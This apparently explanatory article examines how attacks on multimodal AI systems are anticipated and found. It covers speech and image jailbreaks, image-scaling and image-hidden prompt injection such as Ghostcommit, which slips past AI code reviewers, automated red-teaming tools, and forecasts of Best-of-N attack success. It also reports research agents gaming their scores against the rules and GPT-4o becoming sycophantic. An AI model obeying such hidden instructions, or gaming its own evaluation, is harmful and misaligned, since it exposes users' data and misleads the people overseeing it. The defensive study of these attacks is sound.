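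These results also count against the premise that safety training doesn't cover a new modality. If it hadn't covered speech, saying a harmful request aloud should have worked. The share of answers without a refusal phrase did rise from 10% to 26%, but the answers were hardly more harmful. Both the safety training and the methods for bypassing it had carried over to speech.

How the developer should defend against attacks in voice messages depends on why they work. If the safety training didn't cover harmful speech, the developer would need to train the model on it. If speech and text share a weakness, it makes more sense to replay the known typed jailbreaks as recordings and fix whatever lets them through in both modalities. Better alignment between speech and text would close the gap in safety training, but would make a shared weakness easier to exploit.

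### Predictions that failed for a while

Attacks have been harder to transfer between models than from text to speech. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that image jailbreaks transferred poorly, often failing after small changes to a model's architecture. The successes of 2023 had suggested that attackers could optimise an image on a public model and use it to jailbreak commercial ones. Images did transfer to Google's Bard when the goal was to make it misdescribe a picture, so the result depended on the attacker's goal.

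Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, show that an older attack, UMK, could fail on models other than the one used to build it. UMK was built using one Qwen model, and it made that model comply with 97.8% of the harmful requests in a test set. Five other models complied with an average of 20.0% under the attack, down from 40.6% without it.

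Cui and colleagues then built a single image that transferred much better. They required it to keep working when moved, rotated or resized, and rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. Patterns resembling letters emerged in the image, perhaps because many vision models learn to read text. The rates below are shares of harmful requests, averaged over models not used to build the image.

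| Test | No attack (%) | UMK (%) | New image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, five open models | 40.6 | 20.0 | 71.1 |
| AdvBench, five open models | 6.0 | 5.2 | 52.2 |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.1 | 21.8 | 58.5 |
| Mixed requests, three commercial models | 20.0 | 14.6 | 32.3 |

The image accounts for only part of the attack's success, because the attack also rewords the request. On AdvBench, the rewording alone raised average compliance across four of the open models to about 25%, and adding the image raised it to 57.6%. On LLaVA, one of the four, compliance reached 91.2% with the rewording alone, and the image added less than two percentage points.

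The gain on commercial models was also modest, at about 12 points, and the three models were small and are old by the standards of late 2026: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Cui and colleagues found that the attack generally transferred less well to larger models, but that it transferred better when they built it on a larger model.

Image attacks failed to transfer in 2024 partly because they were weak, as with optimised text attacks in 2023. Zou and colleagues overturned the earlier text result in about a month, but a good image attack took more than a year. A developer who relied on poor transfer in the meantime was largely right, and could have used the time to limit what a successful attack would do.

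### Old flaws in more powerful products

The image-scaling attack described earlier fits the three premises well. Suppose software shrinks a picture from 3,584 pixels across to 896 by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction, so that only one pixel in 16 reaches the model. An attacker can alter those pixels to determine the image the model receives, while a person looking at the original mostly sees the other 15 in each 16. Real scaling methods usually blend neighbouring pixels, but some still give a few of them most of the weight.

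Academic researchers warned about image-scaling attacks in 2020, five years before Trail of Bits used one against production systems. In the firm's test of Gemini CLI, the hidden text led the assistant to send the user's calendar entries to an outside address, according to Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems*. The assistant sent them through Zapier, a service that connects apps, under a setting that approved every tool call automatically. With that setting off, the user would have had a chance to refuse.

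CyberMaterial's *AI Attack Hides Prompts in Images* (2025) suggests fixing both the scaling method and the approvals. A better scaling method removes only the scaling flaw, while approvals also help against instructions that arrive in other ways.

A developer who understood the cause could have asked where else a person and a model might see different versions of one file. One example is a high-dynamic-range photograph, which can contain a gain map, extra data that a suitable screen uses to brighten particular areas. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) describes camouflage attacks that use gain maps.

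Coding assistants are a more recent case. According to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), agents on the code-sharing site GitHub commonly hold an access token, and some also have access to a command line and secrets such as passwords. Any account can trigger many of these agents by opening an issue (a bug report or request). Most of them also receive a page's raw text, including parts that the site never displays.

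In June 2026, researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme hid instructions in a clean-looking repository to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, run malicious commands, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). Two weeks later, on July 11, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City published Ghostcommit, an attack that put its instructions in a PNG image. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, it stole a project's entire file of secrets.

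Ghostcommit, a proof of concept, shows how an attack that AI code reviewers catch in text can get past them in an image. When the researchers wrote their instruction as plain text, two reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately flagged it as a serious problem, Cyber Security News reports. The researchers then split the attack between a harmless-looking text file and an image that the file referred to. The reviewers skip images by design, according to Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026), but the coding agent that later worked on the project could read them. The developers had covered the attack in only one modality because the reviewers guarding the agent read fewer modalities than the agent did.

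Hyrax reports that 73% of a sample of 6,480 proposed code changes in 300 busy public projects received no meaningful review, which suggests that many attackers wouldn't need an image.

The attack's success depended on more than the model. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the same model followed the instructions hidden in the image in two coding tools but refused in Claude Code. This makes it harder to predict from one attack to the next, because Claude Code was the tool that had failed in June. A developer who learns that a model is or isn't vulnerable still has to test it inside the product.

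### Counting the hits and the misses

Prediction looks easy when the cases are told in this order, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. In 2020, image scaling was one of many published flaws, and no popular assistant could read a calendar and send it to a stranger.

Citation habits also make these predictions look more reliable than they are. Suppose 20 papers each name five places where their attack might appear next, and 10 of these 100 predictions come true. Later papers will cite those 10, so a reader who follows the citations will find only correct predictions, even though just 10% came true.

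Vague predictions also get more credit than they deserve. Carlini and colleagues conjectured only that a better text attack "may" work, which no failed attack could have refuted. They still deserve some credit because they published the conjecture and their reasons beforehand, and in those reasons they had identified the factor that later changed, the strength of the search.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues conjectured that similar attacks existed for audio, lidar (distance measurement by laser), depth maps and heat maps. They also expected broader harm once language models controlled robots and other software. Optimised audio attacks now exist, and the attack on Gemini CLI is an example of harm through other software. The predictions about lidar, depth maps and heat maps are harder to judge because almost all the studies in Jain and colleagues' review concern images, video or audio. The lack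 of results for other modalities may only mean that few people have looked.

How often a prediction proves right can depend heavily on its wording. Chen and colleagues' study compares typed and spoken versions of three jailbreaks on five models, giving 15 pairs of results. A prediction that the spoken version would keep at least half of the typed version's score would have been right for 11 pairs. A prediction that the score would drop by no more than 0.1 would have been right for four. Someone who made either prediction could later say they had predicted that jailbreaks would carry over to speech.

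For the developer, the prediction that voice messages will have some weakness is almost certainly true and almost useless. A better one might be that, within three months of launch, a tester will get the assistant to forward private mail using a spoken instruction that the filter blocks when typed. This prediction tells the developer what to test, and it can turn out wrong. If the developer writes down ten of these before launch and keeps the failures, the next ten should be better. (Putting numbers on how often attacks will succeed is a separate problem.)

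### A grid for the screenshot assistant

Threat modelling is a systematic way to make such predictions. The developer lists every route by which outside material reaches the model, everything an attacker might want, and the permissions each goal requires. The grid below does this for the screenshot assistant. "Shown" means researchers have demonstrated a similar attack in another system, and the other entries are judgements.

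| Input route | Goal: send private mail to a stranger. Needs: mailbox access and sending | Goal: mislead the user. Needs: only a reply | Goal: run up the bill. Needs: unlimited output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on the screen | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Incoming email | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Picture that the system shrinks or alters | Shown, with calendar entries | Shown, with wrong labels | Shown, with altered pixels |
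| Voice message (planned) | Plausible | Plausible | Untested; perhaps a long recording |

The first two rows deserve to be taken seriously. The browser company Brave found that instructions invisible to people could reach AI browsers through screenshots, and some of these browsers run while the user is signed in to email or a bank. Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, quotes Brave's warning that merely summarizing a web page could then make the user lose money or private data. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails from real attackers, designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

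The grid also shows what a defence covers. A filter for planted text covers only one row, so the developer needs a new filter for each new route. Asking for confirmation before the assistant writes to a new address covers the whole first column, including the voice row, and capping the length of answers covers the third. Nothing comparable protects the second column, because the assistant can't do its job without replying, so the developer should probably focus most of the filtering effort on that column.

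Each new feature adds more than one thing to test. Adding voice messages took the grid from nine squares to 12. Letting the assistant make payments would add four more, including one for payments triggered by voice messages. If one team adds voice and another adds payments, it's quite possible that neither will test that square.

The permissions are the easiest part to get wrong, because a system can have one that nobody meant to give it. An assistant that can't send email can still leak data by displaying an image from the web, because the program contacts the server that holds the image, and the address it requests can carry data. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists coding tools that leaked information this way in August 2025. It also lists Amp, an agent that an attacker could trick into editing its own settings to give itself permission to run new commands.

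### What the catalogues leave out

Public catalogues are another place to start. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks largely by what the attacker wants to damage, so it helps fill in the goals. MITRE ATLAS, run by a US non-profit, arranges techniques by the stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to final impact, and illustrates them with incidents and demonstrations. It helps trace how an attacker would get from an email to the mailbox. Earlier editions of the top-ten list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) have included excessive agency, where a system has more permissions than it needs. This corresponds to the permissions in the grid.

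The catalogues contain knowledge that a grid doesn't. Somebody filling in the row for pictures would probably write "picture" and not think of resizing unless they had read about it. The catalogues also give companies a shared vocabulary, so a report about one product is useful to the developer of another.

But a catalogue describes techniques in general, and the danger often comes from how one product combines ordinary parts. A team using Ghostcommit's target tools couldn't have learned from an entry on prompt injection that its reviewer ignored images while its coding agent read them. The team had to compare which inputs the two components could read. A catalogue built from incidents and demonstrations also leaves out techniques that no one has found yet.

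Catalogues of attacks also leave out harm that involves no attacker. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published openly on GitHub. The developers had asked AI coding agents to attach screenshots of unreleased work to code changes, and the agents had put them where anyone could see them. Nobody had planted an instruction or altered an image. A grid that starts from attackers' goals would miss this too, but a developer who had written "can publish images" under permissions would have had a reason to ask which images, and who could see them.

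A developer can see from a grid that spoken instructions to forward mail should be tested, but not which of the countless possible recordings will work. People or programs have to search for those.

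## Automated and human search for failures nobody has listed

Suppose the developer of the screenshot assistant automates the testing with a program that generates attacks, tries them and scores the results. Somebody still has to decide beforehand what the program may try and what counts as a failure, and those decisions limit what it can find, however long it runs.

Most of the optimised attacks described so far come from searching for an input. The attacker chooses a kind of change, such as altering each pixel by at most two brightness levels, and a program finds an image that works. This search cannot find other kinds of attack, such as a voice message. Other programs search for strategies, which a person could explain in a few sentences and use in many different images. More recently, AI agents have begun to search for attack methods, the algorithms that produce the inputs.

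| What the program searches for | What people fix beforehand | What it can never find |
|---|---|---|
| An input, such as one altered screenshot | The kind of alteration, the goal and the score | An attack that needs another kind of alteration |
| A strategy described in words | The tools, the goal and the judge | Anything the tools can't build or the judge doesn't count |
| An attack method | The score and the type of input | A failure that doesn't improve the score |

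### Finding mistakes without knowing the right answers

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a program that looks for mistakes in systems that turn text into pictures, video or 3D scenes. These mistakes can happen without an attacker, such as when someone asks for a shelf with a few books and gets a full shelf.

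Many such systems read the request with CLIP, a pair of encoders that put pictures and matching captions close together in one vector space. MultiMon relies on what Tong and colleagues call erroneous agreement: if two sentences mean different things but produce the same output, at least one of the outputs must be wrong. So a program can find errors without anyone telling it what the right pictures look like. The process has four steps:

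1. MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. Among the pairs that a second text encoder rates as clearly different, it keeps the 150 that CLIP rates as most alike.
2. A language model reads these pairs and describes the general types of failure behind them.
3. A language model writes 82 new pairs for each type, and MultiMon counts how many of them CLIP again rates as nearly identical.
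4. People enter some of the new pairs into image generators and check the pictures.

MultiMon used GPT-4 and two collections of sentences to find 14 systematic failures, each a pattern that covers many sentences. One is that CLIP largely ignores quantifiers, so it gives almost the same vector to descriptions of a shelf with "a few" books and a shelf with "many". Others involve negation, numbers, spatial position and who is doing what to whom. For 12 of the 14 patterns, CLIP confused at least half of the newly written sentence pairs.

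Researchers already knew some of these weaknesses, so GPT-4 might have learned about them from its training data. Tong and colleagues checked this by asking language models for likely failures without showing them the collected pairs. The models named only 2 of the 14 weaknesses, and their descriptions led to new failures 29.3% of the time. Most of the discovery therefore came from the collected pairs, which suggests the method may also find failures nobody has listed.

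The mistakes also appeared in pictures from four generators, including Midjourney 5.1, all of which probably use CLIP. Two of the researchers labelled pictures for 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a version of it that had started with random pairs, without knowing which were which. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and about 20% of the others.

Systems with other encoders made many of the same mistakes. Tong and colleagues tried 27 inputs on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, and about 70% produced failures on each, even though DALL-E 3 came out after they had found the inputs. But they took those 27 from the figures in their paper, and researchers tend to put their most striking cases in figures, so the rate for typical MultiMon inputs is probably lower.

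They then reran the whole search on T5, DeepFloyd's encoder, and found eight failures, two of which they describe as unique to T5. One of these two, confusion about time, is also on the CLIP list, so a short description evidently doesn't identify a failure very precisely.

MultiMon depends heavily on the sentences it starts with. It found confusion about numbers in only one of the two collections, and confusion about time only in the other. It misses any pair that the second encoder also confuses, and any case where a system treats two inputs differently but gets both wrong. Because a language model has to put the pattern into words, MultiMon is a poor way to find failures such as those caused by a faint change to thousands of pixels.

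The screenshot assistant's developer could apply the same logic to pictures by looking for screenshots that the vision encoder represents almost identically even though their words differ. A screen that reads "Forward this" and one that reads "Do not forward this" would be a worrying pair.

### A tree of strategies

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) describes a program that searches for ways to jailbreak models that take in pictures and text. The program keeps its strategies in a tree. The root is the goal of getting the model to produce unsafe content, the branches are broad categories of approach, and the leaves are concrete strategies written in words.

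A language model called the orchestrator writes three to six strategies from one worked example. A language model with 11 image tools then turns each strategy into pictures and prompts, and a checker discards any that don't follow the strategy. Llama Guard 3 judges whether the target model's answer is unsafe. If an attempt fails, the program identifies a likely reason and tries again, up to five times.

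After that, each round either refines one existing strategy or adds a new one. The orchestrator goes through the strategies from the most to the least successful and refines the first one that exceeds a threshold, unless it has already refined that strategy twice. If none qualifies, it reads the whole tree and writes a strategy meant to differ from everything there. With $N$ strategies so far and a maximum of 15, the threshold is

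$$\tau(N)=\max\left\{0.4\left(1-\frac{N}{15}\right),\,0.1\right\}.$$

The threshold for improving a strategy falls as the tree fills up. With five strategies in the tree, it is 0.4 × 2/3, or about 27%. With 12, the first term is only 8%, so the minimum of 10% applies. If the best strategy works on 20% of the test requests, the orchestrator looks for a new strategy when the tree has five, but tries to improve the best one when it has 12.

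The drawback of this minimum is that the program never refines a strategy that works on fewer than 10% of requests. In 2023, a similar rule would have ended work on optimised text attacks against Vicuna about a month before GCG showed that they could work.

Li and colleagues tested TreeTeaming on 12 models, using 500 harmful requests. It succeeded on 89.5% of the requests on average, and it beat every earlier method they compared it with on 11 of the models. The table shows success rates for six of the models.

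| Model | Plain request (%) | Best earlier method (%) | TreeTeaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.4 | 81.8 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.2 | 44.2 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.2 | 70.6 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 60.4 | 61.6 |

In every row but the first, the best earlier method is MML, a single attack designed by hand. It did better than TreeTeaming on GPT-4o and almost as well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it worked on fewer than 2% of requests to three of the weaker models, because it relies on visual skills that they lack. An automated search on those models would have dropped it at once. A search on today's model can therefore miss attacks that only become possible when models improve.

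The success rates need some discounting. Three of the ten categories of request are legal, financial and health advice, so some of the "unsafe" answers are fairly mild. TreeTeaming's rate rises with the number of strategies and attempts, so part of its lead over single attacks may come from making more attempts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also old models by now.

The results on transfer are more useful for anticipating attacks. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the pictures and prompts that TreeTeaming had made for DeepSeek-VL, a weaker model, they worked on only 18.8% of requests. When the program reused only the strategies and built new pictures and prompts for GPT-4o, they worked on 81.6%, close to the 87.6% it reached by searching on GPT-4o from the start. Some of that gain must come from the fresh attempts, which used feedback from GPT-4o. Still, a developer who stores strategies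 as well as examples can reuse the strategies to test a new model in about seven hours, compared with almost 12 for a full search.

### Measuring whether a strategy is new

Li and colleagues also report that TreeTeaming's strategies are more diverse than those of 15 earlier methods combined. They use CLIP to turn each strategy's name and prompt into a vector, then measure the distances between vectors. For 15 strategies found against GPT-4o, the average nearest-neighbour distance was 0.275, compared with 0.263 for the earlier methods. For five strategies, it was 0.205 compared with 0.215, so the earlier methods were slightly more diverse.

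This measures how spread out a set is, which is different from how new it is. Imagine strategies as points on a line, with known strategies at 0 and 10. A program that rediscovers exactly those two gets a spread of 10. A program that finds two unknown strategies at 4 and 6 gets a spread of 2. To measure novelty, one would instead take each new strategy $s$ and find its distance to the nearest known one:

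$$\text{novelty}(s)=\min_{k\in K} d(s,k),$$

where $K$ is the set of known strategies. The rediscovered pair would score 0 and the unknown pair 4 each.

Even that would only work if distance between vectors reflected a difference in how the attacks work. CLIP is an odd choice for this, since MultiMon showed that its text encoder confuses sentences that differ in negation or in who does what, and two strategies could differ in that way. One old trick in two different wordings could also look like two discoveries. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores the pictures, and they say there is no established way yet to measure diversity across text and images.

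Some evidence suggests that such distances track attack families only weakly. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) sorted 117 weaknesses of AI agents into eight families by mechanism and compared the vectors of their descriptions, using a different encoder. The average similarity was 0.281 within families and 0.218 between them, a difference so small that distance alone would often put a weakness in the wrong family.

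A more practical test of novelty is whether existing defences stop the attack. The developer could train a filter on all known strategies and see how many new ones get through, much as Zaro tested network detectors on families missing from their training data. An attack the filter blocks may still be original, but the developer has less reason to worry about it.

TreeTeaming's fixed set of 11 tools can produce a practically endless supply of pictures. The tools rotate, recolour, blur and combine pictures, and two kinds of tool generate or edit pictures from a written description. Chains of up to three tools allow 11 + 121 + 1,331 = 1,463 sequences, and the image generator accepts any description.

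All of TreeTeaming's attacks consist of still pictures with typed prompts. None of its tools makes sound or sets individual pixels, so it won't discover a spoken attack or the image-scaling attack. Its goal never changes either, so it won't find a picture that runs up the owner's bill. It can find new instances and perhaps new families of attack, but no new goals and hardly any new routes.

The checker may also discard useful test cases. When Li and colleagues ran the program on GPT-4o without the checker, the test cases it would have rejected still worked 14.6% of the time. These cases had strayed from the written strategy, so at least some may have worked for reasons nobody had written down. They might well be a good place to start looking for unlisted failures.

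### Agents that do the research

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents develop attack algorithms. Their main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with working code for 33 published attacks and their results. In each of about 100 rounds, it proposed an algorithm, wrote it, ran it with a fixed amount of compute and read the result. The algorithms search for short strings of text and need white-box access to the target model.

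The agent's score was the loss, which reaches zero when the target model is certain to produce the output the attacker wants. Panfilov and colleagues ran the final test on cases the agent had never seen. On 40 such requests, the best new algorithm got past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for other models, 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best published attack.

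Another algorithm from this project succeeded in all 50 tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning. The agent had developed it on three unrelated models, where the task was to force out random strings of text. (The goal in the 50 tests was harmless: making the model print one particular word.)

Most of the improvement came from combining parts of earlier attacks and tuning their settings. New ideas were rare, and most of them were ways to get a stalled search moving again. To test how much the agents depended on earlier work, Panfilov and colleagues gave them only GCG, the 2023 text attack, instead of the full library. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached a loss of 2.12 instead of 0.12, and GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 instead of 1.06. The agents could still look up other earlier work on the internet, and Claude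 found another published method there.

Such agents are therefore good at finding attacks close to existing research. That covers many real attacks, which are also recombinations. Ghostcommit, for example, combined hidden instructions with an image that reviewers didn't read. But the results are weak evidence that agents would find a family of attacks unlike any already published. Panfilov and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what research agents can do, and suggest that their set-up discouraged new ideas by making the agent run a complete attack for each thing it tried. That's plausible, though they didn't test a different set-up.

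The agents also found ways to improve the score without improving the attack. Late in one run, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed and trying many random starting points. This lowered its training loss but did not help on the unseen cases. GPT-5.5 put the target text into its own starting input, a shortcut that was harder to catch. That version did even better on unseen targets, with a loss of 0.04, and fell behind only on the prompt-injection task. Testers therefore need a different task as well, because unseen examples of the same task don't always expose a shortcut.

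Mao and colleagues tried to make the search produce explanations as well as attacks. Their program tests two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using several AI agents acting as researchers with separate roles. One must first write down why the target should fail, under what condition, and what result would prove this wrong. Another then designs the attack. After the attack has run in a sealed-off environment, a third compares the record with the prediction and marks the prediction confirmed, falsified or inconclusive.

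The program keeps an explanation only if the evidence holds up. It needs at least three confirmations, at least one successful attack among them, and a score of at least 0.6 on

$$\frac{\text{confirmations}+1}{\text{conclusive tests}+2}.$$

Three confirmations in three tests give 4/5, which passes, while three in five give 4/7, or about 0.57, which fails. Adding 1 to the number of confirmations and 2 to the number of tests keeps a short lucky streak from being scored as certainty.

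In the final test, the program got one attempt at each unseen case and no feedback. It succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best competing search method. The competing methods had used a weaker language model for their research, but when Mao and colleagues ran their program with the same model, it still led on two of the three test sets and tied for first on the other. On one of the sets, though, the attacks supplied with the benchmark did slightly better than the program's.

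Removing parts of the program showed that success during the search can be a misleading guide to success on unseen cases. One of the AI researchers is a critic that reviews the collected explanations every ten rounds. In one setting, removing the critic lowered the success rate during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered the rate on unseen cases by almost 18 percentage points.

### What people add to the search

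All of these programs worked towards goals that people had given them. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming in AI has mostly narrowed to finding flaws in existing models. The practice grew out of Prussian war games and later became a way for organisations to challenge their own assumptions.

One proposal is to red team the whole system at every stage, from the first idea to retirement, as well as testing the model. At the start, testers would ask whether the product needs AI at all and what it must never do. Later, they would ask how people might misuse it or rely on it too much. The team would include lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the product's field as well as engineers.

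In open-ended red teaming, the testers choose what to look for. For the screenshot assistant, a program might try ten thousand pictures with hidden instructions, while a colleague from customer support might point out that people leave the assistant running during video calls, so it reads other people's private messages as they appear on the screen. This failure involves no attacker, and a judge model would have missed it because nobody had specified it as one. A colleague with that knowledge could have helped the developers in the *PixelLeak* case.

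Majumdar and colleagues argue for this but don't measure whether broader teams find more failures. They also see a place for automation, since much of what is now called red teaming is structured testing that programs could do. If so, it makes sense to automate the repetitive part and have people work on questions that programs can't investigate. Human testing also has limits, since most of it is in English and many testers know little about law or other cultures. Constant exposure to harmful material can also hurt testers.

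Large groups of people can find many exploits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 in 19 AI systems, and a contest by Nasr and colleagues also included human red-teamers. But the number of exploits is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses there are. The 117 weaknesses that Mao and colleagues found fell into only eight families, and thousands of successful prompts could easily share one cause.

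Casper and Mindermann report that in April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect that GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic (inclined to agree with and flatter its users). The model later affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. They call for fast, exploratory testing with broad coverage before release, to catch risks that developers don't know about.

### What developers have promised

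Few developers have publicly committed to this kind of search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, rated the documents in which 12 AI companies set out how they manage catastrophic risks. It scored each document on 65 criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Every company scored 10% or less on finding previously unknown risks, and a score of 10% means the document barely acknowledges the issue.

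Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering kinds of risk it hadn't already identified. Nor did any company score above 10% on using red teaming results to update its account of how harm could occur. A company could therefore find a new risk by chance and have no stated procedure for deciding what else it implies.

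The 12 companies scored poorly, with a median of 18% and a top score of 34%, for Anthropic. None offered a good example of how to find unknown risks, though for most of the other gaps at least one company had at least a partial example to copy. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%.

These scores cover only the companies' written frameworks, and what the companies do may be better. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it, because Stelling and colleagues counted only commitments in the framework itself. They rated a version from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The frameworks also deal mainly with dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so a company with a low score might still search hard for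 new image or audio attacks under another policy.

Outside testers could fill part of the gap, but what they can search for depends on their access. Anyone who can send pictures to a model and read its answers can run something like TreeTeaming. MultiMon requires the encoder's vectors, and the algorithms from *Claudini* require the model's gradients. To ask the questions Majumdar and colleagues have in mind, testers would need design documents, permission settings and staff willing to talk to them. An evaluator with only a chat window can discover that the screenshot assistant obeys a hidden instruction, but will have trouble discovering that its mailbox permission is wider than anyone intended.

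### Whether to publish the tools

Tools that find new attacks are dual-use, since attackers can run them too. When a single attack is published, the developer can fix it, which makes it much less useful, but attackers can keep using a published search tool to find new attacks after each fix. In a small demonstration of the danger, Tong and colleagues used two of the failures MultiMon had found to write many prompts that got past Midjourney's filter for gory images, with less than ten minutes of human work.

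They give three reasons for thinking that MultiMon helps defenders more:

- An attacker needs only one failure, while a defender has to find them all, so a systematic tool is worth more to the defender.
- MultiMon works best with a good collection of inputs, and the companies that run these systems have their users' real requests.
- Attackers find existing failures anyway, so keeping them secret doesn't protect anyone for long.

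The argument that an attacker needs only one failure is weaker than it looks. An attacker who can't find one without help gains a lot from the tool, and gains again whenever the developer fixes that failure. The argument about data is better, but it applies only to MultiMon. TreeTeaming starts from one example and needs no user data, so an outsider can run it about as well as the developer.

Publishing failures can help attackers find them sooner, even if they would have found them anyway. Tong and colleagues took this into account by testing Midjourney's filter, which the company could update because the system is closed, and by sending the company their results before publication. A developer cannot update the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

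Panfilov and colleagues expect little serious misuse of their algorithms, because these need white-box access and don't make jailbreaks dramatically stronger. But white-box access is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Casper and Mindermann put the best downloadable models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. And going from 47.5% to 80% against a safety filter is a big improvement for an attacker.

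Keeping the search program secret probably wouldn't achieve much, because it consists of a commercial coding agent, a scoring script and instructions to keep trying. The library of earlier attacks mattered far more. All 33 attacks were already public, but in tests the agents did much better with working code for all of them in one place than with one attack and internet access. Panfilov and colleagues published the attacks their agents discovered, along with the evaluation code. This gives a better starting point to anyone who runs a similar search, including developers who want to test a defence against strong attacks.

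The best evidence that such tools help defenders comes from repairs made with them. Mao and colleagues used their explanations of why attacks work to write a patch for each family of weakness, such as a check for authorisation before a privileged action. Together, the patches lowered the success rate of attacks on one test set by 41 percentage points, 14 more than the strongest general-purpose defence. The attacks were not adapted to the patches, so the benefit against a determined attacker is probably smaller. Still, developers who know why an attack works can see what to change, which they may not learn from even a large set of successful prompts.

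That suggests publishing the explanations and repairs widely, but giving the search tools and working attacks to affected developers first. Early access helps only if the developer can fix the problem in time. Midjourney could change its filter quickly, but correcting CLIP's confusion about quantifiers would mean retraining most of the systems built on it.

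## Extrapolating how often attacks will succeed

Once a search has found an attack that works, the developer can measure how often it succeeds in a short test, but attackers may keep trying for much longer. People can forecast numerically how much more often a known attack will succeed when attackers try more times or spend more money. Most of these forecasts concern the share of harmful requests on which at least one of $N$ attempts works.

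### Trying again at random

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) studied an attack that needs almost no skill. A program repeatedly sends a model a harmful request, changing it at random each time, until the model complies. It varies details such as the capitalization of typed requests, the font and position of words in an image, and the speed or background noise of a recording. The study tested 159 requests, with up to 10,000 attempts each for text and 7,200 for images and audio.

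| Model | Typed (%) | Image (%) | Audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 56 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 33 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 25 | 59 |

These models are old now, but the difference between one attempt and many is still striking. When asked once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. Making a hundred attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on 50% of the requests.

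The successful variations were mostly lucky draws. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, they worked only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. An attack that depends on luck is a good candidate for forecasting, and the success rate (ASR) did follow a fairly regular curve:

$$-\ln(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}.$$

This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor, $10^{-b}$. A larger $b$ means that the success rate rises faster with more attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the final success rate. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). But they were consistently too low for models on which the final success rate was high, and those are the models a developer should worry about most.

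### A worked forecast

Suppose the developer of the screenshot assistant runs this attack with images, and it succeeds on 20% of requests within 100 attempts and on 45% within 1,000. Then $-\ln 0.20 = 1.609$ and $-\ln 0.45 = 0.799$. The second number is 0.496 times the first, so $b = -\log_{10} 0.496 \approx 0.30$. Another tenfold increase, to 10,000 attempts, should shrink the number by the same factor, to $0.799 \times 0.496 = 0.396$. The forecast success rate is therefore $e^{-0.396}$, or about 67%.

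If the 45% was really 40%, $b$ falls to about 0.24 and the forecast to about 59%, so a five-point error in the measurement becomes an eight-point error in the forecast. Five points is only eight of the 159 requests, so a slightly different choice of requests could easily produce an error that size.

Published figures allow a rough check. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A power law through the first two points predicts 68% for the third. That is fairly close for a different kind of attack, especially since Hughes and colleagues left the first few attempts out of their own fits.

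### Why persistence pays off slowly

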